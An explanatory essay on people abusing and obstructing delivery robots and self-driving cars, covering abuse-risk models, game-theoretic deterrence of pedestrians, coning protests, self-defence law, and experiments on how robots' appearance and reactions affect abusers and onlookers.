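P(abuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.084 − 0.5935·n − 0.003218·t))

Here n is the number of other children present and t is the length of the interaction in seconds. When one child has been alone with the robot for 30 seconds, the exponent is 3.084 − 0.097 = 2.987, and the chance of abuse is 1 / (1 + 19.8), or 4.8%. With a second child present, the chance rises to 8.4%.

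| Other children present | Chance after 30 seconds | Chance after 5 minutes | Time until the chance reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 10.7% | 8 min 48 s |
| 1 | 8.4% | 17.9% | 5 min 43 s |
| 2 | 14.2% | 28.3% | 2 min 39 s |
| 3 | 23.0% | 41.6% | Already above 20% |

Each extra child multiplies the odds of abuse by about 1.8, the same increase as three more minutes of interaction. A robot's planner should therefore react more strongly to a growing group than to one child who lingers.

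The Osaka planner used the formula to compare the places where the robot could go next. For each one, it simulated how nearby people would move and estimated the chance of abuse. It then sent the robot to a safer spot, near the children's parents or in a crowd. With the planner, 1 of 26 children abused the robot, compared with 7 of 31 without it. The robot also moved faster with the planner, averaging 321 mm per second instead of 261, presumably because fewer children held it up. Both speeds are far below a child's walking pace, so the robot cannot have avoided abuse by outrunning children.

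The evidence is weak. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. One more abusive child in the group with the planner would have raised it to about 0.16. Children also arrive together and copy each other, so 57 children provide less information than 57 independent cases.

Escaping also interrupts the robot's work. A robot meant to talk to children can't do its job if it leaves them, but a delivery robot only has to take a detour. An operator could refit the formula with data from its own streets, but at an incident rate of 0.5% it would need about 3,800 deliveries to record as many cases of abuse as the Osaka team had. Until then, a simple rule, such as moving on when a second child joins in, is probably good enough.

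### Why always giving way invites blocking

Most people who hold up a robot just want to cross, and they have noticed that it stops for them. Once people learn that a robot always gives way, it makes no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that pedestrians would cross more aggressively in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars have to stop. Motherboard's *why self driving cars could be a dream come true* adds that criminals could exploit this behavior to herd a car somewhere they could take it over.

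A short calculation shows how large a threat would be needed to change this. Suppose that a pedestrian gains T by going first and loses C if the vehicle does not yield. If the vehicle fails to yield with probability q, pushing ahead is worth (1 − q)·T − q·C on average, and waiting is worth nothing. Pushing ahead stops paying when

q > T / (T + C)

Saving ten seconds by stepping in front of a robot is worth 5 cents to somebody who values their time at $18 an hour. If a bump from a slow robot costs that person the equivalent of $1 in pain and annoyance, the robot would have to fail to yield more than about 4.8% of the time (0.05 / 1.05) to deter them. A vehicle that always yields deters nobody. Human drivers deter pedestrians without meaning to, because drivers are sometimes distracted and a car can kill. If being hit costs the equivalent of $1 million, a one in 20 million chance of being hit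 is enough to deter the same person.

Even a threshold of 4.8% would lead to regular collisions. If a fleet had 1,000 contested encounters a day and one pedestrian in ten pushed ahead, about five encounters a day would end in contact. Pedestrians would also be slow to notice the threat, because somebody who pushed ahead 20 times would have a 38% chance of never seeing a vehicle fail to yield. The company would therefore have to advertise that its robots do not always stop.

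There is some evidence that people exploit cautious vehicles. Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, said in 2019 that people bullied the cars "because we won't take a position on it", according to Gizmodo. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one participant said that other cars dared to cut in front because the robotaxi would not compete for a lane. Another recalled seeing a robotaxi stand still for more than 30 minutes while it let others go.

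On the sidewalks of Seoul, however, pedestrians stepped aside for delivery robots, so the robots did not freeze. People do not seem to have moved out of fear, since *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes them fiddling with the robots' antennas and opening the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Stepping around a knee-high robot takes about a second, which may be less trouble than finding out whether it will stop. Freezing is probably a bigger problem on roads, where going first can save a pedestrian a long wait.

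### Playing chicken with a real vehicle

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and whoever swerves loses. Sequential Chicken, a model from 2018, applies this to a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths cross. It divides both paths into boxes. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. Each wants to pass the crossing point as early as possible, but if both reach it at the same time, each receives a penalty, U. The model measures U in seconds so that a collision can be compared with a delay.

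To solve the game, the software works backwards from the crossing point. With y boxes left for the vehicle and x for the pedestrian, the value of a position depends on the four positions that could come next:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle SLOW | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Vehicle FAST | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The value v(y, x) is what the players can expect at the Nash equilibrium of this table, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. There, both players choose at random, and the chance that each yields on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. If only one player yields, the other goes through first. There is always a small chance that neither yields, which makes the threat credible.

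Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, were the first to demonstrate this model with a real self-driving vehicle and human subjects. Their vehicle carried one person and moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times, putting one foot on every floor tile to slow them to the vehicle's speed. They were told that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first. A passenger held down a switch to keep the motors running and released it if a collision looked likely. The volunteer then counted as "dead" and failed the crossing. To keep the contests even, the passenger moved the vehicle's starting point after each round, closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had.

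The researchers recorded 572 moments at which a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them. Few pedestrians had yielded when they were four metres from the crossing point, but almost all had done so by the time they reached it, unless the vehicle had yielded first. The model closely predicted this increase in yielding.

A collision penalty of only 3 seconds gave the best fit, whereas the vehicle's software assumed 100. In the one-shot formula, a pedestrian who saves one second and fears a 3-second penalty backs down only if the vehicle refuses to yield in more than 25% of encounters. With a 100-second penalty, 1% is enough. People would surely give up more than 3 seconds to avoid being hit by a car, so the low figure probably reflects the slow speeds and the passenger with the switch. Soni and Fox suggest that the volunteers may also have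 been avoiding the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close, which would count as a small penalty of its own.

The experiment cannot show how much better the vehicle did than one that always gives way, because every volunteer faced the same controller. A company would also struggle to copy the setup. Soni and Fox had to remove pedestrians from the data that the standard obstacle-avoidance software uses, so only the passenger's switch could prevent a collision.

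The passenger made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These may be the most informative crossings in the experiment for an operator worried about hostile bystanders, because a few people tested the safeguard once they knew that someone would always stop the vehicle.

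### Punishing people who push in

Threatening to delay people who block the way is safer than threatening to hit them. Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested the threat of delay in an online driving game, described in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A participant and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds each and earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds the crossing took.

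For a control group of 18 people, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. For the other 37, it honked as it backed off. In the next round it took the bridge first, whoever had the right of way, and blocked the human for 18 seconds, honking throughout. It went back to normal driving after a round in which the human respected the right of way.

The researchers computed this punishment instead of choosing it by hand. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response to it. A Stackelberg punishment is the strategy that earns the first player the most while keeping the other player's earnings at or below a chosen limit, in this case 2 cents. Blocking the bridge forever would be the harshest punishment, but it would also leave the car stuck there.

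About 15% of the participants never pushed in. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group pushed in again, compared with 17 of the 31 whom the car punished (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "it only took one time" to learn that the gain disappeared in the next round. The honking may have contributed to this difference, since the control group never heard it. Cooper and colleagues found that without the horn, participants did not understand why the car was behaving that way.

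Punishment like this is hard to use on a street, because it works only if the same two parties meet again and the car recognises the person. In the simplified game that the researchers used to compute it, going first was worth about 12 cents to the human and waiting about 10, so a human who pushed in gained about 2 cents but lost about 8 to the punishment in the next round. A driver who considered only the money would still push in if the chance of being recognised and punished were below roughly a quarter. In a city the chance is far lower, unless the operator uses number plates or face recognition, and residents already object to the cameras. The punishment would also hold up drivers behind the car on the bridge who had done nothing.

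A city could impose the penalty itself. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist and a car meeting at a zebra crossing. If the car is self-driving, it always stops and the cyclist always rides across. They then give the car priority and fine the cyclist 15 points for crossing when the car has to stop. In the new equilibrium, the cyclist waits and the car goes.

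The fine does not achieve this alone. Michieli and Badia also raise the reward for waiting while the car has stopped from 3 points to 15, on the grounds that waiting is now the correct behaviour. If that reward stayed at 3, riding across would still score more than waiting, at 20 − 15 = 5 points. The fine would have to exceed 17 points to change this, even if the police caught every offender, as the model assumes. If they caught one in a hundred, it would have to exceed 1,700 points, nearly three times the 600 points that the model then deducts from a cyclist who rides across and is hit by the car. Taking priority away from pedestrians so that robots can run on time would also give protesters a much stronger grievance.

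### People who want the machine to stop

These models describe impatient people, who lose something when the vehicle blocks them, but hostile people often want the vehicle to stop. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, September 2025) describes a crowd in San Francisco that cheered as a man jumped off the top of a Waymo just before 2 a.m. Three Waymos stalled before the police cleared a way through.

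The deterrence formula still applies, but T now includes the pleasure of stopping the vehicle. If a teenager gets $5 worth of fun from it and a bump costs them $1, the vehicle would have to refuse to yield more than 83% of the time to deter them. Someone hoping for a viral video or an injury claim may not even count a bump as a loss, in which case no threat works. The 18-second punishment from the bridge game would reward such a person, since they want to see a honking car block a bridge.

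Organised attackers are harder still to deter. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) considers people who block roads to paralyse a whole fleet of robotaxis or couriers, much as a flood of requests paralyses a website. It uses real courier routes in ten cities to look for weak points in each road network. Attackers had the advantage in most cases, and most of the cities would need better infrastructure to defend driverless vehicles.

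An operator that cannot deter people from blocking a robot can still shorten each delay. If a detour would add D seconds to the trip, the robot can wait D seconds and then take the detour if the person is still there. It then never loses more than twice the time it would have lost had it known in advance when the person would leave. A 200-metre detour takes about 133 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, so the robot loses at most four and a half minutes, less than half the delay that Carolyn Marvin, the protester in Philadelphia, says she usually causes. If the person follows the robot, further detours are pointless and the robot should call for help.

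Stopping later would also save some time. In Soni and Fox's experiment, most people gave way only in the last few metres, so a robot that stops four metres away from everybody would stop for people who were about to step aside. A robot moving at half walking pace can stop in less than half a metre, so it could approach at that speed and stop close to the person without risking a collision. On a crosswalk, where pedestrians have priority, it should still stop early.

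### The legal and moral objections to threats

Even a vehicle that never hits anyone can frighten people by coming close, and Soni and Fox suggest that this discomfort could replace real collisions as the threat. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) includes comments from San Francisco residents who have experienced it. One wrote that the cars "harass pedestrians in marked crosswalks by creeping up on us". Another said that the cars stop at an intersection but then set off while someone is still crossing, and called this disrespectful to elderly people and children. In both cases, the cars put pressure on pedestrians who had the right of way.

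Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, explain why a frightening robot may also be a legal liability. American law generally lets people use force if they reasonably believe they are about to suffer physical harm and their response is proportionate to the threat. A mistaken belief can still be reasonable. A robot is property and has no right to defend itself, so destroying one may be a proportionate response to a fairly small threat. The details vary by state.

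People will move for a bluffing robot only if the bluff convinces them, but a convincing bluff may also justify kicking the robot over.

A robot can cause this fear even if it isn't programmed to threaten anyone. In one hypothetical scenario from Zhu and colleagues, a robot follows a tired person walking home at night, keeping a distance its planner is set to treat as polite, then speeds up to overtake. In another, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers meant this as a harmless gesture, but it is so unexpected that it alarms the person. These cases suggest that at night a robot should not trail one person for long, and that it should either overtake with plenty of room or hang back. It should also be noticeable, since the same paper recommends against silent, stealthy robots.

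Backing off helps legally as well as practically. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man kicked another and then stepped back. The court held that by stepping back he had withdrawn from the fight and regained his right to defend himself. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a reversing robot the same way, but self-defence requires imminent harm, so a person who chased a retreating robot to kick it would have a weak claim of self-defence.

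Zhu and colleagues also recommend that companies publicly promise to value a person's physical well-being above the robot's in any conflict. This should make people less afraid, but they would also know that any threat from the robot is a bluff.

Soni and Fox defend small threats by pointing out that human drivers make them too. On this view, a very small risk to a pedestrian is acceptable if it lets vehicles get through a city. The argument has some merit, because a robotaxi that never moves may lose its passengers to human drivers, who take larger risks. But most of the risk from human drivers comes from mistakes that they try to avoid. A company that programmed its cars to yield only 99% of the time would be choosing how many people to endanger, and it would get the benefit while pedestrians took the risk. The argument is even weaker for a sidewalk robot, because the worst outcome of waiting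 is a late delivery.

### Cones

Unlike a person standing in the way, a traffic cone keeps blocking a robot after whoever placed it has left. Anyone can buy a cone for under $20, and drivers have to obey cones even when no workers are in sight, because road crews use them to close lanes.

Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* notes that university researchers who studied pranks on driverless cars found several weak points. UC Irvine (2022) reported a test-course experiment in which boxes, bicycles, bins and cones beside the road, outside the car's path, could make a driverless car stop abruptly.

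In the summer of 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel put cones on the hoods of robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars were easy to disable because their developers had made them as cautious as possible whenever they were uncertain, according to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*. InsideHook's *It Turns Out Traffic Cones Can Stop Some Self-Driving Cars* reports that members of the group told NPR they resented their city being used as a testing ground.

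In a statement relayed by Slashdot's *Does 'Coning' Self-Driving Cars Protest Tech Industry Impacts?*, the group said that the cars were not wheelchair accessible and did not pull up to the kerb, and that taxi drivers could lose their jobs. The statement ends with a list of 266 incidents. Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* reports that one robotaxi drove over a hose that firefighters were using at a fire. A company can fix the fire-hose problem with better software and the accessibility problem with different cars. Improving cone recognition addresses neither complaint, but it is a better response to someone like the man in Denver who trapped Waymos in order to egg them.

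Some people interfere with driverless cars mainly for amusement. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) calls this griefing, a term from online gaming. The paper avoids "bullying" because not everyone who interferes means to be violent or demeaning, although any delay is a problem for the car. Its five studies, run over four years in three countries, used ordinary cars with fake lidar sensors, a "Driverless Vehicle" sign, and a driver hidden in a costume that looked like a car seat. Ten cases of griefing occurred, ranging from playful to aggressive. A person was driving each time, so driving software cannot have provoked the griefing. The belief that nobody was at the wheel may have been enough to provoke it.

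In the longer paper accompanying the video of these cases, Moore and colleagues propose principles for designing cars to cope with griefing. They call these speculative and offer them to start a discussion, so they are best treated as ideas to test. They also say it is unclear how long griefing will take to subside on its own.

### Getting a trapped vehicle moving

Making cars more likely to ignore cones is the obvious fix, but it could send more of them into real construction zones. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven into such zones, including six cases in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco area in May. The Western Journal's *Thousands of Self-Driving Cars Recalled After Vehicles Drove Through Construction Zones* (2026) quotes a passenger who said that his car "went through the cones and then sped up". In November 2026 Waymo issued another recall,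 over its cars' handling of closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police cars weave across all the lanes to hold traffic back. California had by then banned the company's cars from freeways.

The deterrence formula can also give the confidence a car needs before it ignores a cone. Suppose that obeying a fake cone costs $20 in lost time, and that ignoring a real one costs $10,000 on average, including the small chance of hitting a worker. The car should ignore the cone only if the chance that it is real is below 20 / (20 + 10,000), or 0.2%. If the car calculates a 95% chance that the cone is a prank, it should still stop.

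A cone on a self-driving car's hood is almost certainly a prank or a protest, because road crews don't put cones there. The car still can't simply drive off, because the cone may block its sensors or fall under another vehicle, and whoever put it there may be standing nearby. Cones on the road are harder to judge. A lone cone in a lane that was open five minutes ago, with no signs, workers or flashing lights, is suspicious, but it could also mark a new pothole.

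| Response | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a misplaced cone | The cone is on the vehicle, or nothing else nearby suggests a closure | Driving into a real work zone |
| Backing out | The cones are only in front, and the road behind is clear | Hitting a cyclist or pedestrian behind the vehicle |
| Rerouting | There is another street, and nobody follows | Letting one person close a street to the whole fleet |
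| Calling a person | The radio link works and somebody is free | Long waits when many vehicles call at once |

A sensible planner would combine these. It would back out and take another street if it can, since that is safe even if the cone was placed for a good reason. If it is boxed in, it would call a remote operator, who can check the camera images and decide whether the cone belongs there. It should call immediately if someone is inside, as when men blocked a Waymo carrying a woman, a case The Autopian discusses.

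The operator can also warn the rest of the fleet so that other cars avoid the blocked street. The warning needs to expire after perhaps 15 minutes unless a person confirms the closure. Otherwise, a prankster with one cone could keep robotaxis off the street all day instead of stopping just one car.

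## What the robot should look like, say and do when abused

When a robot can't get around an attacker or leave, its appearance and responses can still affect what happens. Designers can give it a face in the hope that people will treat it more kindly, and they can program it to ask the attacker to stop, plead, shout, shut down or call for help. Most experiments on these options used small robots indoors, so operators have to judge how well the results apply to a sidewalk at night.

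### Whether a face protects a robot

Serve's robots have eyes, and so do the Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia, whose eyes change expression. Companies add such features to put people at ease, and people might also kick a robot less often if they like it.

People who watch an attack on a robot seem to mind more if it looks partly human. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 adults one of three 35-second videos. One showed somebody breaking the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. Another showed people kicking and pushing a two-legged robot, which kept falling over. The third showed people hitting, shoving and taunting a humanoid. Viewers' average anger score was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid, so viewers were angrier about the two-legged robot than the spider, but a more human body and face did not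 make them angrier still.

Guilt was also highest for the two-legged robot. Yang and colleagues call the difference between it and the spider significant too, but their own comparison gives only p < 0.10. Software that read viewers' faces through their webcams detected the most anger while they watched the two-legged robot, which they also rated the eeriest. Their unease did not stop them from being angry on the robot's behalf, although the uncanny valley hypothesis holds that nearly human machines repel people.

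The videos differed in the kind of abuse, from snapping off legs to shouting taunts, as well as in the robot's shape. Some viewers took the spider video for an engineering test, and one called it "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage". The lower anger may partly reflect what the attacker seemed to be doing.

Experiments in which people abuse the robot themselves are less encouraging. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) measured how much verbal abuse participants gave to virtual robots. The less of a mind participants attributed to the robot, the more aggressively they responded, but the robot's human likeness did not predict aggression. After a prompt meant to make them feel powerful, participants were less abusive to the less humanlike robot. Designers may find the link with perceived mind hard to use, because people may decide that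 a robot is mindless in order to excuse insulting it.

Ouellette likewise found that human features on a delivery robot did not reduce aggression. In a conference talk, *From Fiction to Friction* (2025), she reported that aggression increased when she framed the robot in a dehumanizing way. These findings are compatible if contempt for a robot makes people more willing to abuse it, but adding human features is not enough to make them less willing. Her former adviser, Donald Hantula, argued in Billy Penn for leaving delivery robots as "rectangles on wheels".

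These results are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured how spectators feel, while Ouellette, like Keijsers and Bartneck, measured what people would do to the robot. A humanlike robot can win a crowd's sympathy without deterring the person kicking it. Sympathy may also depend on the robot's size. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023), a review that includes a survey, cites research in which people judged mistreatment of a large robot to be less abusive than mistreatment of a small one.

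An operator could cheaply test whether eyes reduce incidents by putting stickers over them on half its fleet. If 1% of deliveries by robots without eyes lead to an incident and eyes cut this to 0.75%, detecting the difference with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power takes about 21,800 deliveries in each group. A fleet of 100 robots making 20 deliveries a day each would finish in 22 days, or longer if incidents cluster.

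### Asking people to stop

A polite request works on most people, because most people in a robot's way are not hostile. In an Osaka shopping mall where researchers studied children's abuse of a robot, the robot asked anyone blocking it to step aside and turned back if they did not, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. Quartz's *A robot is bullied by children* reports that passersby mostly complied, but groups of children often did not.

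Asking people to stop works less well when they already know that they are misbehaving. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) stood a 58 cm robot on a table at a New Zealand university, where it offered cookies to passersby. A researcher posing as a student controlled it from a few metres away. The experiment tested whether people distrust overly generous offers, but some passersby misbehaved unprompted. Twenty-one stole cookies and nine touched the robot. When it asked people to stop, two left and most of the others were amused.

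Pleading for mercy seems to work no better. Strait and colleagues cite several studies in which people were generally unmoved by a robot's pleas for sympathy, and pleading did not stop the man in Moscow.

Some evidence supports a gentler approach. In *Please Be Nice*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied a robot's replies in a simulated interaction as the bullying became more severe. Empathetic spoken replies promptly reduced participants' tendency to bully, which the researchers attribute to remorse. But they also found that a person's disposition may override this effect. If Strait and colleagues are right that people who abuse robots are also more abusive towards other people, the worst offenders will be the hardest to move to remorse. A simulation also lacks the friends who laugh at the abuse or film it.

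Ending the conversation is the verbal equivalent of walking away. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a talking robot head that answered visitors' questions in a large British church for three days. The team and the church had agreed that the robot would end a conversation if someone repeatedly went off topic. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore".

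One insult is weak evidence against ending conversations, since the robot did get out of an unproductive one. But the robot's voice imitated a woman's, and Blair and colleagues note that abuse of conversational systems is often sexist. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which abuse distressed observers more when the robot was presented as female, and they suggest a neutral or male appearance for robots likely to be damaged. A neutral voice is a sensible default because it costs nothing extra.

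A robot should not answer rudeness with rudeness. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude even to a rude robot. They mainly worried about the effect on other people and on the rude person's own character. Those who defended the rudeness sometimes pointed out that the robot had been rude itself, so a robot that insults people back gives them an excuse for being rude.

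### Showing anger

People often express anger when somebody keeps getting in their way, and most observers understand it. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tested whether a robot could use it to stop a single child from blocking its path, before other children joined in. They first showed ten members of their laboratory videos of real robot abuse and asked how they would react in the robot's place. From the answers they designed three displays:

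- **Furious:** the robot spins left and right, swings its arm and speaks loudly, quickly and at a higher pitch, with lines such as "Get out of the way, now!"
- **Quiet:** it looks down, swings its arm as if clenching a fist and speaks in a louder but deeper voice.
- **Scolding:** it points at the child and lectures in adult language that is slightly too hard for a child.

The displays built up gradually. The software kept an anger score between 0 and 100, which changed over t seconds as follows:

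While someone blocks the robot: score = min(100, score + 2t)

Otherwise: score = max(0, score − 0.5t)

The robot made calm requests when its score was below 65. It showed mild anger from 65 and strong anger from 95. A child who stood in front of a calm robot triggered mild anger after 32.5 seconds and strong anger after 47.5. The score fell a quarter as fast as it rose, so a robot at the maximum score needed 70 seconds without interference to return to calm requests. A child who blocked the robot in short bursts, for less than a fifth of the time overall, would never have made it show anger.

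In an online survey, 112 adults confirmed that all three displays looked angry. Then 23 children aged 7 to 9 each spent four six-minute breaks from arithmetic problems in a room where the robot was driving up and down. In one break the robot only made calm requests, and in each of the others it showed one of the three kinds of anger. It wore a different hat and name tag each time so that the children would think they were meeting four robots.

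Because children in a laboratory might not have blocked the robot unprompted, a student assistant first stood in its way, invited the child to do the same and then sat down in a corner. The researchers counted only what the child did after that.

Children blocked the robot an average of 4.65 times when it made calm requests and 2.91 times when it showed furious anger, a 37% reduction (p = 0.011). The effects of quiet anger and scolding anger did not differ significantly from that of calm requests. The paper's overall test presumably contains a misprint, since its F statistic of 12.7 would give a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.013, but either p-value is significant.

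No kind of anger significantly changed the total time that children spent blocking the robot. A few children ignored the anger and blocked the robot for very long periods in every condition. A delivery company would care more about this result than about the 37%, because ten obstructions of five seconds delay a robot as much as one of 50 seconds. Fewer obstructions might still help in a busy mall, where each one gives a second child a chance to join in.

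It is unclear why only furious anger worked. Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot was scarier. Nine children called it scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot and five of the quiet one. Perceived intelligence doesn't explain it either. Both adults and children rated the scolding robot more intelligent than the furious one, but it was no better at keeping children out of its way.

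The setting also limits how well the result applies to a street. The assistant had just shown each child that blocking the robot was allowed, and two children said that the robot did not really seem to be patrolling. Children often followed close behind the robot or walked beside it, and it did not react because its software only detected people in front. A robot that reacts only to blocking would not respond to an attacker behind it.

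### Getting onlookers to step in

Onlookers may have more influence over an attacker than the robot does. For *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues asked 48 adults to learn Braille letters on a tablet, each alongside a man who posed as another volunteer but worked for the researchers. When he got an answer wrong, he abused Cozmo, a small toy robot on the table, first swearing at it and later shaking it and knocking it over. Depending on the condition, Cozmo ignored him, looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds, or reacted with a mixture of sadness and anger.

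Forty-five of the 48 participants set the robot upright again. Thirty-eight did so in front of the man, after an average of seven seconds. Nobody directly told him to stop, but 27 made some discouraging comment, such as asking why he was angry. Because nearly everyone helped, the experiment had little chance of showing whether one robot reaction brought more help than another. The researchers estimated that detecting any difference would take about 1,200 participants.

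The shutdown did change how people felt. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when the robot shut down and 5.06 when it ignored the abuse. Their distress averaged 5.71 when the robot shut down and 4.46 when it reacted emotionally. Five people complained that the emotional robot was annoying. Tan and colleagues suggest its anger may also have made it look able to defend itself.

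Some of the same researchers later tested whether other robots could prompt people to intervene. Connolly and colleagues at Yale published the experiment in 2020, and IEEE Spectrum describes it in *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* A participant and a researcher posing as a volunteer built structures from blocks with three Cozmo robots. When one of the robots made a mistake, the researcher insulted it, shook it or threw it across the table. Each time, the mistreated robot looked sad and shut down for ten seconds. In one group the other two robots did nothing, and in the other they turned towards the mistreated robot and looked sad too.

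Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots looked sad, but they did not report more empathy for the victim or see the treatment as more abusive. A simpler explanation than empathy is that the researcher told this group that the robots "looked sad for him", which may have made participants feel they should respond. Among those who didn't step in, six saw no need because they thought robots have no feelings or the abuse would not break the robot. Five felt shy, scared or uncomfortable about confronting the researcher.

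Marynel Vázquez, who worked on both experiments, recommends that an abused robot show sadness and shut down for a few seconds, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Braille experiment, the shutdown upset people without measurably increasing the help they gave. In the Yale experiment, the victim shut down in both groups, so it can't show whether shutting down helped. Sad companion robots are also hard to arrange on a street, where delivery robots usually travel alone.

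Both experiments took place in a safe room with a tiny robot and an abuser who was no threat to anyone else, but an onlooker on a street at night may face a drunk stranger. A robot can also lose people's goodwill through its own behaviour. In a pilot version of the Yale experiment, the robot destroyed a structure that the participant had helped to build, and one participant then mistreated a robot too.

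People who have joined in abusing a robot may still help it later. In *Qualitative Research of Robot-Helping Behaviors in a Field Trial*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita examined 72.25 hours of video of a robot handing out leaflets in a mall. The robot dropped a leaflet 47 times, and in one case the person who helped had abused it earlier. A robot that shouts at everyone who has blocked it once could put off some people who would later help it.

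In an interview with Temple Now, Ouellette lists not helping a stuck robot as a form of robot abuse, along with kicking and graffiti. Her definition is broader than most, and too broad for an operator to use, because a passerby who ignores a company's fallen robot has done nothing hostile. Counting such people as abusers would inflate the incident rate.

### Alarms and calls to the control centre

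An alarm alerts people nearby, but they still have to work out what is wrong. The K5's alarms went off during the 2017 attack, but one case can't show whether the noise discouraged the attacker. Starship also fits an alarm to its delivery robots. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of alarms against vandals.

False alarms are likely to be the main problem. Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and passes 50 people on each, and its software misclassifies one harmless encounter in 1,000 as an attack. It would sound one false alarm a day. If 1% of its deliveries led to a real incident, it would sound a justified alarm only once every five days. Five out of six alarms would be false, and the neighbours would soon ignore them.

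A spoken warning gives people more information. *Reaction to vandalism*, by Layer and Pollmann, describes a design pattern for the German research institute Fraunhofer IAO. If someone kicks or hits the robot repeatedly or hard, it says "I will contact my control center" and shows a connection being made on its screen. The idea is that people usually stop breaking the rules once they know they have been caught.

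Layer and Pollmann rate the pattern as initially validated through user studies and say this combination was significantly more effective than others, but they give no numbers. They also recommend adding a sound, although the pattern's entry on sound contains only placeholder text. They advise building in automatic detection and reporting so that a human operator can step in, which may be more important than the wording.

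The warning should be true. Cooney and colleagues mention a woman who pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope robot in 2019 to report a fight, but the button did not connect to the police. If a robot says it is calling for help and nobody responds, regular vandals learn that they can ignore the warning. Onlookers who would have phoned for help may also not do so, because they think the robot already has.

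The table compares the main reactions. The figures for leaving come from the Osaka planner.

| Reaction | Study or case | Sample | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Tan and colleagues, conference room | 16 of 48 adults | Onlookers setting the robot upright | No detectable difference from other reactions |
| Polite request | Quartz, Osaka mall | Passersby | Moving aside | Most moved, but groups of children often did not |
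| Request to stop | Lebrun and colleagues, university building | People stealing cookies or touching the robot | Leaving | Two left, most others were amused |
| Plea | Moscow attack | One man | Stopping the attack | He knocked the robot over |
| Ending the conversation | Blair and colleagues, church | One group of visitors | What they did next | One visitor insulted the robot |
| Shutting down | Tan and colleagues, conference room | 16 of 48 adults | Onlookers' distress and help | More distress than with an emotional reaction, no detectable increase in help |
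| Furious anger | Nishiwaki and colleagues, laboratory | 23 children | Obstructions per child | Fell from 4.65 to 2.91, total time unchanged |
| Alarm | K5 in a parking lot | One man | Stopping the attack | Unknown, though police arrested him |
| Leaving | Brščić and colleagues, Osaka mall | 57 children | Share who abused the robot | Fell from 7 of 31 to 1 of 26 |

Leaving is the only reaction here that was tested against a comparison group on abuse that people began without prompting, and even that result narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the laboratory studies included drunk adults, thieves or people filming for an audience, who probably cause most of the expensive damage to delivery robots.

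### The trouble with acting hurt

A robot that whimpers when someone kicks it is only simulating pain, because there is no reason to think that a delivery robot feels any. Its operator uses the whimper to make strangers protect company property. The strangers are distressed, as the participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment were, and may be injured if the attacker turns on them. Cooney and colleagues cite a legal scholar, Mamak, who considers human-like robots undesirable partly because people might think that a human is in trouble.

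There is still a case for displays of distress, which can accurately signal that the machine is in trouble and that what is happening to it is wrong. Nishiwaki and colleagues raise the possibility that abusing robots makes people less sensitive to mistreating humans. If so, a robot that makes an abuser feel guilty might also protect people. But this is a hypothesis, and operators have a financial interest in believing it because they pay for repairs.

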